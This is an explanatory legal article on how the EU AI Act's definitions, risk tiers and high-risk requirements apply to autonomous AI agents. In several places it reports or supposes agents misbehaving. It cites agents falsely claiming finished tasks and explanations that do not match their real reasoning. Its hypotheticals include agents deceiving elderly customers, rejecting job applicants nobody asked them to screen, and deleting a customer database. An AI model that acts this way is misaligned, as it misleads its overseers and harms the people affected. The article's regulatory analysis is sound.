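# The EU AI Act and sandboxes as constraints on autonomous AI agents

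## How the AI Act is built and where AI agents fit in it

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, some of which are still to come. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in April 2021, well before companies began to sell AI agents in any number. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps, with little human involvement between them, and uses tools that change things outside itself. The Act has no category for such systems, but its rules apply to them through definitions written for AI in general.

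The Act also provides for "sandboxes", a word with two meanings that people often confuse. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a public authority lets a company develop and test an AI system for a limited time, under an agreed plan. A technical sandbox is an isolated computing environment that prevents a program from affecting anything outside it. The amended Act adds to the confusion by describing the regulatory programme as a "controlled environment", which an engineer would take to mean an isolated machine. A company can take part in the programme while its agent works on the open internet, and it can run an agent on an isolated machine without involving any authority.

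### Product-safety law for software

Lawmakers modelled much of the Act on EU product-safety law, which covers toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that law, a manufacturer must show that its product meets certain requirements before the first sale, and authorities then monitor the market. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the Act as a set of outright bans combined with product-safety rules of this kind, to which negotiators later added separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act therefore places every duty on a person or organisation rather than on the agent itself, usually because they built, sold or used a product.

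The product is normally an *AI system*, the Act's main unit of regulation. Article 3, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines the parties around it. A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts the system into service under its own name, whether or not it charges money. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A hobbyist who runs an agent on his own mailbox is therefore not a deployer, even if the agent sends messages to other people. A bank that builds an agent for its own back office is both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use.

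Many duties depend on *placing on the market*, which means first making a system or model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* interprets this broadly for models, including access through a programming interface, downloads and integration into an application. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers providers outside the EU that sell into it, and foreign providers and deployers when someone in the Union uses their system's output.

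Another important definition for agents is *intended purpose*, which is the use that the provider specifies in a system's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This is much harder to state for an agent marketed as able to do whatever the customer asks than for a program that sorts CVs.

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's whole design rests on three assumptions that agents break: that one can draw a boundary around a system when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that the provider's role is clearly distinct from the deployer's. They grant that these assumptions may be workable for much conventional AI. Their complaint is that the Act fits agents poorly, which is different from saying it doesn't cover them, because a law can apply fully to a technology and still do little to control it.

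### The tiers, and a separate track for models

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The next level covers high-risk systems, which are either part of a regulated product or intended for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. The Act's heaviest requirements apply to these systems. *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, lists the requirements as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

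The next level covers systems that have only transparency duties, which Article 50 sets out. All other systems fall into the bottom level, where the Act requires very little. Providers and deployers of any AI system do have a duty concerning their staff's "AI literacy", but a 2026 amendment weakened it. They previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as far as they could, but now they have to take measures that support its development and need not guarantee any particular level in any individual.

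A single system can have duties from more than one of the four risk levels, although the Commission's pyramid diagram suggests that each system belongs to only one. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* notes that the disclosure duties of Article 50 apply regardless of risk class, so a high-risk recruitment agent that chats with applicants has to meet both those duties and the high-risk rules.

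The Act regulates general-purpose AI (GPAI) models separately. It defines them as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different systems or applications. The large language models behind today's chatbots are typical examples. Chapter V places duties on providers of GPAI models, and heavier duties if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission can also designate a model as posing it. A model becomes part of an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as an interface through which people or programs can use it.

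### What makes a system an agent

People use the word "agent" for many kinds of software. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) ties the term to five functions. An agent plans by breaking a high-level goal into smaller tasks and choosing their order. It calls external tools, such as databases, web browsers and code interpreters. It carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one. It changes things elsewhere by, for example, sending emails, editing files or making payments. It also adjusts to results, so after a failed step it may retry, try another way or hand the matter to a human. The paper treats tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

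Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that illustrates the list. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine and told it to stock what employees wanted, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. The agent noticed demand for speciality drinks, found suitable products and adjusted its stock to employees' preferences. But it also kept selling metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and by the end of the month the business had lost money. A later version, at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

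Whether the vending agent is an "AI system" depends on the definition in Article 3(1). The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 break that definition into seven elements, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur lists as machine basis, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs and interaction with surroundings. The vending agent can be checked against them in order.

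An AI agent is machine-based because it is software running on computers. The Act's definition covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", and Nannini and colleagues point out that this phrase includes the whole range, from an agent that waits for confirmation of every action to one that runs unattended. Under the definition, a system "may" adapt after deployment, so adaptiveness is optional. Many agents do adapt, by storing memories of earlier tasks or changing their behaviour after feedback. The objectives can be explicit, such as "make a profit", or implicit, such as the smaller aims an agent sets along the way, which need not appear in anyone's instructions.

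The requirement that a system infer from its input how to generate its output excludes more systems, including a good deal of ordinary automation. A script that reorders drinks whenever the shelf falls below ten cans follows a rule that a programmer wrote, while the agent works out what to order from sales figures and chat messages. Selling a fixed workflow as an "agent" does not make it an AI system under the Act.

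An agent's actions can count as outputs under the definition, even though its examples (predictions, content, recommendations and decisions) do not explicitly include actions. The words "such as" leave the list open, and a language-model agent typically acts by producing text that another program carries out as a command. An order for live fish, for example, begins as text output. The last element of the definition requires that outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments". Nannini and colleagues see this element as what separates an agent from a model that only writes.

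They conclude that an agent satisfies every element of the definition. Gardhouse and colleagues write, a little more carefully, that *most* agents qualify. The difference comes mainly from how loosely one uses the word "agent", and it is hard to think of a system with the five functions above that would fall outside the definition.

### The Commission's answer

The European Commission takes the same position in an entry on its help desk for the Act, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. It explains that an agent will typically contain at least one GPAI model and will constitute an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface. Agents are "not a separate category", and the existing definitions of AI system and GPAI model cover them. The rules for systems and models therefore apply to agents too. The Commission says "typically" because the law does not define "agent"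 and people use the term for different kinds of artefact.

In the entry, the Commission describes its regulatory considerations as "only preliminary at this stage" because the technology is recent and moves fast. Nannini and colleagues quoted the phrase "only preliminary" in April 2026. The Commission has since updated the entry with dates that became law in July, but it still calls its considerations preliminary. Its AI Office, which supervises GPAI models, is monitoring developments and has issued a tender for technical help, one lot of which covers evaluating the safety and security of agents.

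There is a reasonable case for leaving the definitions alone. Nannini and colleagues say the legislature deliberately left out an agent category, defining AI by what it does so that the law would not need rewriting whenever the architecture changed. A special category would also require a definition of what counts as an agent, and vendors would have a reason to design their products to fall outside it. But being classed as an AI system triggers few obligations. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems, and being an agent does not usually make a system high-risk.

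A table in Nannini and colleagues' paper shows how unevenly the Act treats common types of agent. A recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and books interviews is high-risk. A customer-service agent that looks up orders and pays refunds has disclosure duties, unless it feeds into credit or insurance decisions. A coding agent that writes, runs and deploys software, with access to a terminal and cloud infrastructure, also has disclosure duties. Other EU laws, on data protection or the cybersecurity of digital products, may apply to any of them. All three may share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools. The coding agent could probably do the most damage to other people's computers, but the Act puts it in a lighter tier than the recruitment agent because the tier depends on the use and the people whose rights are at stake. Anthropic's shopkeeper would also be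 in the lighter tier, since Annex III does not mention vending machines.

### One agent, two regulated objects

Most companies that sell agents do not train their own models. Suppose a French software company builds a recruitment agent on an American laboratory's model, and a hospital uses the agent to screen nurses. Nannini and colleagues explain that the Act's rules cover the model and the agent separately. The laboratory is responsible for the GPAI model under Chapter V. The software company is responsible for the agent, which is an AI system, under the high-risk rules of Chapter III. The hospital, as deployer, has its own, shorter list of duties.

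If the laboratory sells a recruitment agent of its own, the model and the agent are still separate objects, but one company is responsible for both. The laboratory is then also a "downstream provider", which the Act defines to include a firm that integrates a model into a system, whether the model is its own or another company's. The 2026 amendment gives the AI Office exclusive competence to supervise most systems that come from the same corporate group as their underlying model, while national authorities still supervise the French company's agent.

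This division of labour makes sense for a product whose parts have separate functions, but an agent's bad action may come from the model's training, the tools the software house connected, or the instructions the hospital typed, and none of the three parties can see all of these. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps in knowledge between these roles. The Act partly remedies this for high-risk systems through a written agreement in which the model's supplier and the system's provider specify what information and technical access the provider will get. The Act provides no such agreement for agents outside the high-risk tier.

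### Duties that hold in every tier

Two sets of rules apply to an agent whether or not it is high-risk. The Commission's entry on agents identifies two of Article 5's prohibitions as particularly relevant.

Article 5(1)(a) forbids AI systems that use subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive, techniques if three conditions are met. The technique must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The decision must cause significant harm to somebody, or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) forbids, under similar conditions, AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

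An agent with a sales target might falsely tell elderly customers that their insurance is about to lapse, even though nobody at the company asked it to. Because of the words "or the effect", the prohibition can apply even if nobody intended the distortion. The word "purposefully" is harder to apply, because it is unclear whose purpose counts when the agent planned the tactic itself. In its entry, the Commission treats this as a design issue, saying that compliance may require safeguards during an agent's development to avoid prohibited practices that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. That reading is sensible, but a help-desk answer cannot settle the matter. The threshold of significant harm will also exclude much petty deception, and none of the nine prohibited practices concerns an agent that breaks into a computer or escapes its operator's control.

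Article 50 contains four duties. Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and must mark synthetic content as such. Deployers must disclose the use of emotion recognition and of deep fakes. The important duty for agents is the duty to inform in Article 50(1), which applies to systems intended to interact directly with people. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* page lists agents alongside chatbots and avatars.

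The duty to disclose does not apply where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with an AI system. *Always read the label*, a guide by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that the Commission interprets this exception fairly strictly in its guidelines, and that a human's review of an agent's output does not by itself remove the duty. Agents raise a difficulty that chatbots do not, since an agent that emails a supplier may reach a clerk or another program. Under the draft guidelines, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules*, an agent should disclose what it is every time if its provider cannot reliably predict whether it will meet a human. The European Commission (2026) issued the final guidelines on 20 July 2026. They are not binding, as DLA Piper (2026) stresses, and only the EU's Court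 of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

Disclosing that the agent was an AI would have helped somewhat in the vending-machine experiment, where the agent once proposed to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Disclosure would not have affected the prices the agent set.

### What applies when

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and many of the national authorities that were to enforce the Act were not ready on time. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have begun to apply. The table gives the timetable after this amendment.

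| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions, including those on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the GPAI duties; the transparency duties of Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition (non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material); marking of synthetic content by systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
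| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for every member state to have a regulatory sandbox in operation, alone or jointly |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

The postponement is sixteen months for Annex III systems and twelve months for AI in regulated products. Until it ends, the Act's requirements for the recruitment agent in the French example are no greater than those for the customer-service agent, and the laboratory that made the model is the only party in the chain that already has substantial duties.

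The amended Article 111 also exempts systems from the high-risk rules if they were on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If such a system is intended for use by public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. This deadline is for systems already on the market, although DLA Piper's summary presents it as a general extension for public-sector systems. According to a recital, once one unit has been lawfully marketed, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design doesn't change. That test is workable for a scanner or a lift, but the provider of an online agent may replace the underlying model several times a year, and neither the recital nor the article specifies whether a new model is a significant change of design.

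## When an agent counts as a high-risk system

An AI system can become high-risk under Article 6 of the Act either because of the product it belongs to or because its use is listed in Annex III. Neither route depends on an agent's autonomy or the number of tools it can call.

The Commission had to publish guidelines on Article 6 by 2 February 2026. It missed that deadline because it wanted more time to provide legal certainty, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) followed on 19 May. They have 451 numbered paragraphs and mention agents in two of those on Annex III. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) page still presented them as a draft in September. Even the final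 version will not be binding, although national authorities are expected to use it as a benchmark, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

### The product route

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product or system must need a conformity assessment by an outside body before sale. According to the National Law Review, a safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or one whose failure could endanger them. The Commission's draft distinguishes safety functions from optimisation and quality control, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. For example, an agent that sends lifts to busy floors to shorten waiting times would be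 optimising, while one that stops a lift when the door sensors give odd readings would be a safety component.

Clinical agents are the most likely to become high-risk in this way. An agent that suggests diagnoses from patient data may well meet the definition of a medical device, and Nannini and colleagues point out that its provider must then comply with both medical-device law and the AI Act. An agent that only books a clinic's appointments would not normally meet that definition.

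### The Annex III route and its exceptions

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Each area contains a closed list of specific uses, so working in one of these areas does not by itself make an agent high-risk. In education, for example, the European Commission counts software that watches students for cheating during an exam as high-risk, but not software that checks their homework for plagiarism.

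Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that has a listed use but performs only a minor task within it. The system must fit at least one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already finished, for example by polishing a written text.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a decision without proper human review. An example is a tool that notices inconsistent grading by a teacher.
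- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

The Commission interprets these descriptions narrowly. Sorting school applications by the grade that pupils apply for is procedural, but labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" is a value judgement and does not qualify. Showing an official the relevant legal provisions counts as preparatory, but recommending an outcome in a particular case does not.

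None of the four exceptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it may not involve assessment or prediction.

The draft does not always follow its own definition. It exempts a tool that reports whether an exam candidate's keystrokes and mouse movements are consistent with cheating, on the ground that the tool improves a finished human activity. But a proctor's suspicion is hardly a finished assessment, and the tool appears to evaluate the candidate's behaviour, which would be profiling.

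The provider decides whether an exception applies. If it decides that one does, it must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database, but neither it nor the deployer has to meet the duties for high-risk systems. National authorities can review the decision and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

These exceptions are hard to apply to agents mainly because developers often build an agent from several modules, some of which would qualify on their own. Under the draft, modules count as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The European Commission extends this to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. A provider therefore cannot split a recruitment agent into separate modules for extracting data, scoring candidates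 and writing emails, and then claim an exemption for the first and last. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, says this effectively rules out artificial segmentation.

The draft's other paragraph on agents is more loosely worded. It denies the exceptions to a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", but leaves out the condition about a high-risk purpose and cross-refers to a paragraph on another subject. Taken literally, it would remove the exemption from a tool that finds duplicates in a listed use as soon as any agent could call it. The Commission probably doesn't intend this, since the draft elsewhere preserves the exemption for separable functions.

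### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The Annex III route depends on what a system is "intended to be used" for, which the Commission equates with the intended purpose defined by the provider. The provider must classify the system before selling it, when nobody has used it yet. A test based on capability would make almost every agent high-risk, including those that people buy to write meeting minutes, because a capable language model can carry out many of the uses in Annex III if someone asks it to.

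The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Such misuse does not in itself make a system high-risk. It matters mainly after classification, because the provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of normal use. Providers of other systems have no such duty under the Act.

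For general-purpose systems, however, the European Commission's draft lets foreseeability influence classification. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats its intended purpose as including them, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. This is compatible with the draft's statement, two paragraphs earlier, that misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, if misuse is judged by how the provider sold the system. For example, a customer who screens CVs with a tool advertised for every office task is not misusing it.

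### An agent sold to rank job applicants

An agent sold for ranking job applicants is a high-risk system. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It also covers the selection of freelancers. Nannini and colleagues stress that the provider's description of the technology does not affect the classification.

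In the European Commission's view, the system is still high-risk even if a human always makes the final decision, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for, and human oversight is already a requirement for high-risk systems. The exceptions in Article 6(3) don't apply either, because ranking is a value judgement rather than a procedural task, and predicting how well someone will do a job is profiling.

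A related example in the draft shows how an agent's autonomy can indirectly affect its classification. Software that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has chosen is exempt, because it performs a narrow procedural task. If the software chooses the qualifications itself, from a general description of the post, it is high-risk, because those requirements affect who can get the job. An agent given a broad goal will usually fall into the second category.

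### A coding agent with access to live systems

Annex III does not include software development or server administration, so a coding agent is usually in a lighter tier, even if a software company gives it the credentials to its cloud servers and it deletes a customer database while trying to fix a bug.

The closest entry is point 2, on critical infrastructure. It covers systems meant to serve as safety components in running a country's utilities (electricity, gas, heating and water), its road traffic or its critical digital infrastructure. Examples in Recital 55 are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. An agent that keeps the pressure in a city's water mains within safe limits would be high-risk, while one that writes the same utility's billing software would not. Nannini and colleagues label any IT operations agent in critical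 infrastructure high-risk, which is slightly too broad because only safety components count.

If a vendor advertises its coding agent for running any customer's systems, without exclusions, the draft's rule on broad marketing might bring the agent within point 2. That reading would be hard to justify for an agent that only writes code, since writing a safety component is different from being one. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, may still apply to the agent, and the systemic-risk duties may apply to the provider of its model.

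The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses to it through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. But Article 7 limits additions to the eight existing areas, so the Commission could add coding agents only by fitting them into one of these, most plausibly critical infrastructure.

### An office assistant that screens CVs

The hardest of the three cases is a general office assistant that reads email, edits documents and manages calendars. A manager at a small company might put sixty CVs in a folder and ask it for the best five. This is selection under point 4(a), and because it involves profiling, the exceptions don't apply. Whether the vendor or the small company has the provider's duties depends on what the vendor wrote about the assistant before the sale.

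If the vendor advertised the assistant for any office task and did not consistently exclude recruitment, the draft treats recruitment as part of its intended purpose. In that case, the vendor has been the provider of a high-risk system from the start, and the manager's company is a deployer.

If the vendor did exclude recruitment, clearly and in all its materials, the assistant was not high-risk when the company bought it. Under Article 25(1), however, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The manager's company has arguably changed the assistant's purpose and so taken on a provider's duties for software it cannot inspect. It is unclear whether a single request is enough to change a system's purpose. The European Commission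 is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

DLA Piper (2026) takes the simpler view that users of tools such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT define the intended purpose by choosing the specific use, and may therefore become providers. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which refers to the use intended by the *provider*. The draft's rule on broad marketing also leaves the vendor responsible in many of these cases.

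A ban on recruitment in the terms of use has no effect on classification if the vendor's advertisements show the assistant sorting applicants. Under the draft, stating an exclusion is not enough where the provider's overall presentation promotes the excluded use. If the vendor applies the ban consistently, however, a customer that ignores it becomes the provider, and the vendor may not have to help that customer comply with the Act.

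This second advantage comes from Article 25(2), as the Digital Omnibus amended it. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the original provider must normally cooperate with the new one by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The original provider has none of these duties if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one. The company that knows least about the software can then have the heaviest duties. Many small employers will probably never realise that they have become providers.

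The agent may also take up recruitment without being asked. Suppose the manager tells the assistant to clear her inbox, and it finds thirty job applications, judges twenty of them weak and sends refusals. If the vendor marketed the assistant for everything, the vendor is still the provider of a high-risk system. But if the vendor properly excluded recruitment, no person or company has chosen a high-risk purpose. The manager asked for a clear inbox, which is hard to describe as changing what the assistant is for. The assistant chose to screen the applicants, but Article 25 places duties on distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties, which do not include software.

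The draft's passage on agentic systems doesn't fill this gap, because it applies only where the linked actions serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. The rejected applicants might still have a claim under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions about people. The company's position would also weaken if it learned what the assistant was doing and let it continue, since an authority could then reasonably say the company had adopted recruitment as a purpose.

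### The objection to declared purpose

Gardhouse and two colleagues object in general to classifying agents by the purpose their providers declare. Their analysis extends *Ahead of the Curve* (2025), a report that one of them, Amin Oueslati, wrote with Robin Staes-Polet for the think tank The Future Society. They first point out that a lot depends on high-risk status, and that this status depends partly on intended use. Both points are correct, though model providers have separate duties, so somewhat less depends on high-risk status.

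The next premise is that an agent's general design and adaptability make it hard to predict where people will use it. This is true of open-ended agents such as the office assistant, but not of all agents.

Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid high-risk status by describing its agent's use as something outside Annex III, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use the agent. They conclude that systems with a significant effect on the world may escape the Act's main duties. But they also credit the Commission's draft with "much-needed clarity", and the draft does weaken this part of their argument. If the final guidelines keep the rule, a vendor will not be able to sell an agent for every purpose and rely on a disclaimer to avoid high-risk status.

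The objection now applies only when a vendor carefully excludes high-risk uses and its agent drifts into one anyway. The coding agent is not another example, though it is sometimes treated as one, because its purpose is clear. Lawmakers did not put that purpose on the high-risk list, so better rules for identifying an agent's purpose would not change the result.

Under the draft, a general assistant sold without exclusions could also be high-risk for recruitment, credit scoring and border control at once. Few vendors would want to meet all of those requirements for a product used mostly to draft emails. The obvious response is to exclude every use in Annex III, which would make the third case, where the employer is uninformed, more common.

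### Making an inventory of what the agent does

Nannini and colleagues offer a more practical answer. Writing in April 2026, before the Commission's draft, they respond to earlier criticism of the Act, including The Future Society's. They accept that the framework is under strain, but object that pointing this out does not tell a provider how to comply. In their view, a provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The provider can then see which laws apply. They illustrate the method with nine common types of agent.

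| Type of agent | Typical actions | When it is high-risk, according to Nannini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews | Always (Annex III, point 4(a)) |
| Healthcare | Summarises records, suggests diagnoses, monitors patients | As a medical device (Annex I) |
| IT operations | Diagnoses faults, restarts services, installs patches | In critical infrastructure (point 2) |
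| Finance and accounting | Checks invoices, triggers payments, reconciles accounts | If it assesses creditworthiness (point 5(b)) |
| Customer service | Answers queries, changes orders, pays refunds | If it forms part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Research | Searches databases, summarises documents | If it feeds into high-risk decisions |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys software | No trigger listed |
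| Sales and marketing | Contacts customers, manages advertising campaigns | No trigger listed |
| Personal assistant | Drafts email, books travel, manages calendars | No trigger listed |

For most of these types, the inventory settles the classification. An agent connected to a database of job applicants is almost certainly doing recruitment, and an accounting agent that only matches invoices to orders is not assessing anybody's creditworthiness. The method can also correct the table, which lists no high-risk trigger for marketing agents. If a provider intends its marketing agent to place targeted job advertisements, an inventory of the agent's actions would reveal a use that point 4(a) names.

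It works less well for the personal assistant. The inventory would list a mailbox, a calendar and a document folder, and the people affected would include anyone who writes to the user. None of this shows whether the agent will ever judge a job applicant. Nannini and colleagues recognise the difficulty for platforms that customers can use for anything, and suggest that the operator either restrict the intended purpose, "contractually and technically", or design for the most demanding tier it can foresee.

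The technical restriction is the more useful half of the first option. Nannini and colleagues mention a draft European cybersecurity standard that uses the example of an email agent, which needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. An assistant with only that permission could still have ranked the thirty applicants in the manager's inbox, but not rejected any of them.

They also propose classifying actions while the agent is running. The provider would build a hierarchy of domains, business processes, decision types and individual actions, each labelled with the rules that apply to it. When the agent proposed an action, software would match it to an entry in the hierarchy and work out how much human oversight it needed. In the inbox example, this check could stop the refusals before they went out, provided the software recognised the polite emails as hiring decisions.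 The check would not change the assistant's legal classification, which the vendor fixed before the sale.

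## What the high-risk rules demand of an agent

From 2 December 2027, the French company whose agent screens nurses for a hospital will have to meet the Act's full high-risk requirements. The agent ranks candidates, books their interviews and drafts the emails that tell them the result. The requirements are easiest to apply to a program that gives one answer, such as a credit score, and most of them need some interpretation for a program that takes actions.

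### Risks and data

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights continuously throughout the system's life. According to Nannini and colleagues, the provider must take the agent's level of autonomy into account, which means deciding which actions the agent may take alone. The French company might let the agent book interviews alone but require a recruiter's approval before it rejects anyone.

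Gardhouse and colleagues think a continuous process suits agents better than a single test, because agents often fail only after dealing with people and other systems for a while. They compare this to pricing software at German petrol stations, which researchers found had colluded to raise margins. But Article 9(3) covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. They think this leaves out harm from behaviour the provider did not foresee.

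That seems too strong, because a provider can often reduce a risk without predicting exactly how it will arise. The French company may never imagine its agent writing to a candidate's current employer, but it can prevent this by letting the agent write only to addresses on the application forms. Article 9 refers elsewhere to "reasonably foreseeable" risks, but messages to the wrong people are surely foreseeable as a category.

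Article 10 sets rules for the data a provider uses to train and test a system, including checks for bias. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, object that these rules assume a finite dataset that exists before the system goes live. Their concern is privacy, but the objection applies to bias too. If the agent stores and consults the hospital's past hiring decisions, those decisions can skew its rankings much as biased training data would, even though the agent stored them after the provider's checks.

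### Documents, logs and instructions

The provider must prepare technical documentation (Article 11), build the system to keep logs (Article 12) and give deployers the information they need to interpret its output and use it properly (Article 13). For an agent, Nannini and colleagues would have the provider document how it plans and selects tools, how much it does on its own, whether it keeps learning after sale, and the consequences of each action it can take.

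The Act doesn't list the steps a recruitment agent must log. Nannini and colleagues read Article 12 as requiring enough detail to trace the system's operation after sale, and they recommend recording each tool call, the permissions in force, the data accessed and the outcome. The records should also distinguish actions the user started from those the agent started. For the nurses, the log should therefore show every application the agent opened, the criteria it applied, the resulting scores and the emails it sent. The early steps are at least as important as the final ranking, because the recruiter may never see the name of a candidate the agent drops at the first filter.

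These records need to come from the software around the model, because the model's account is unreliable. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and others in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Research cited by Gardhouse and colleagues found that a model's explanation may not reflect the reasoning that shaped its behaviour. An agent's explanation of why it ranked a nurse ninth is therefore much weaker evidence of the reason than a record that it searched the web for her name just before ranking her.

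Agent developers currently publish little of what a deployer would want to know. In the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 products cited by Nannini and colleagues, fewer than 20% of developers disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported an external safety evaluation. Article 13 did not yet bind any of them, so withholding this information did not violate it.

### What accuracy measures

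Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must state the level of accuracy and the metric used to measure it in the instructions for use.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy requires a standard for judging an output right or wrong, and that many of the tasks people give to agents have none. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. Recruitment has the same problem, since there is no single correct way to rank sixty nurses. The French company could measure how often its agent agrees with experienced recruiters, but an agent that copied their prejudices would score well. The company could also follow the careers of the nurses the hospital hired, but it would learn nothing about the nurses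 who were rejected.

Some steps do have right answers, such as whether an applicant is a registered nurse or whether an interview slot is free. Even then, the accuracy figure depends on whether the provider counts individual steps or whole applications. Suppose an application takes twelve steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the agent gets all twelve steps right in only about 78% of applications (0.98^12). The provider could truthfully declare either figure. A real agent may do better, because it can notice a mistake and try again, or worse, because one early mistake can spoil all the later steps. In both figures, a double-booked interview counts the same as the rejection of a qualified nurse.

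Gardhouse and colleagues' main example of performance is Anthropic's vending machine, which was run by an AI agent. In the first trial, the agent did not notice that customers were exploiting its prices. When people told it that it was a program and could not deliver goods in person, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. Anthropic repeated the trial months later with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as "CEO", and performance in Anthropic's offices improved substantially. The same system then did badly at the Wall Street Journal, where it lost money, though perhaps less than $1,000, since the newspaper article they cite has "hundreds" in its headline.

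They use the trials to illustrate "jaggedness", meaning that an agent's competence varies sharply and unpredictably between tasks. A few runs of one shop are weak evidence about agents in general. The trials also illustrate a slightly different problem from the housing example, because a shop has a clear measure of success, profit, but good results in one office did not predict results in another. A provider that had tested the second version only at Anthropic could honestly have declared a good figure. The French company would face the same problem if it tested its agent on applications for office jobs and then sold it to a hospital.

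The Act requires consistency but does not define it. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that evaluators usually measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time, so it has the same weaknesses as those measures and adds little to them.

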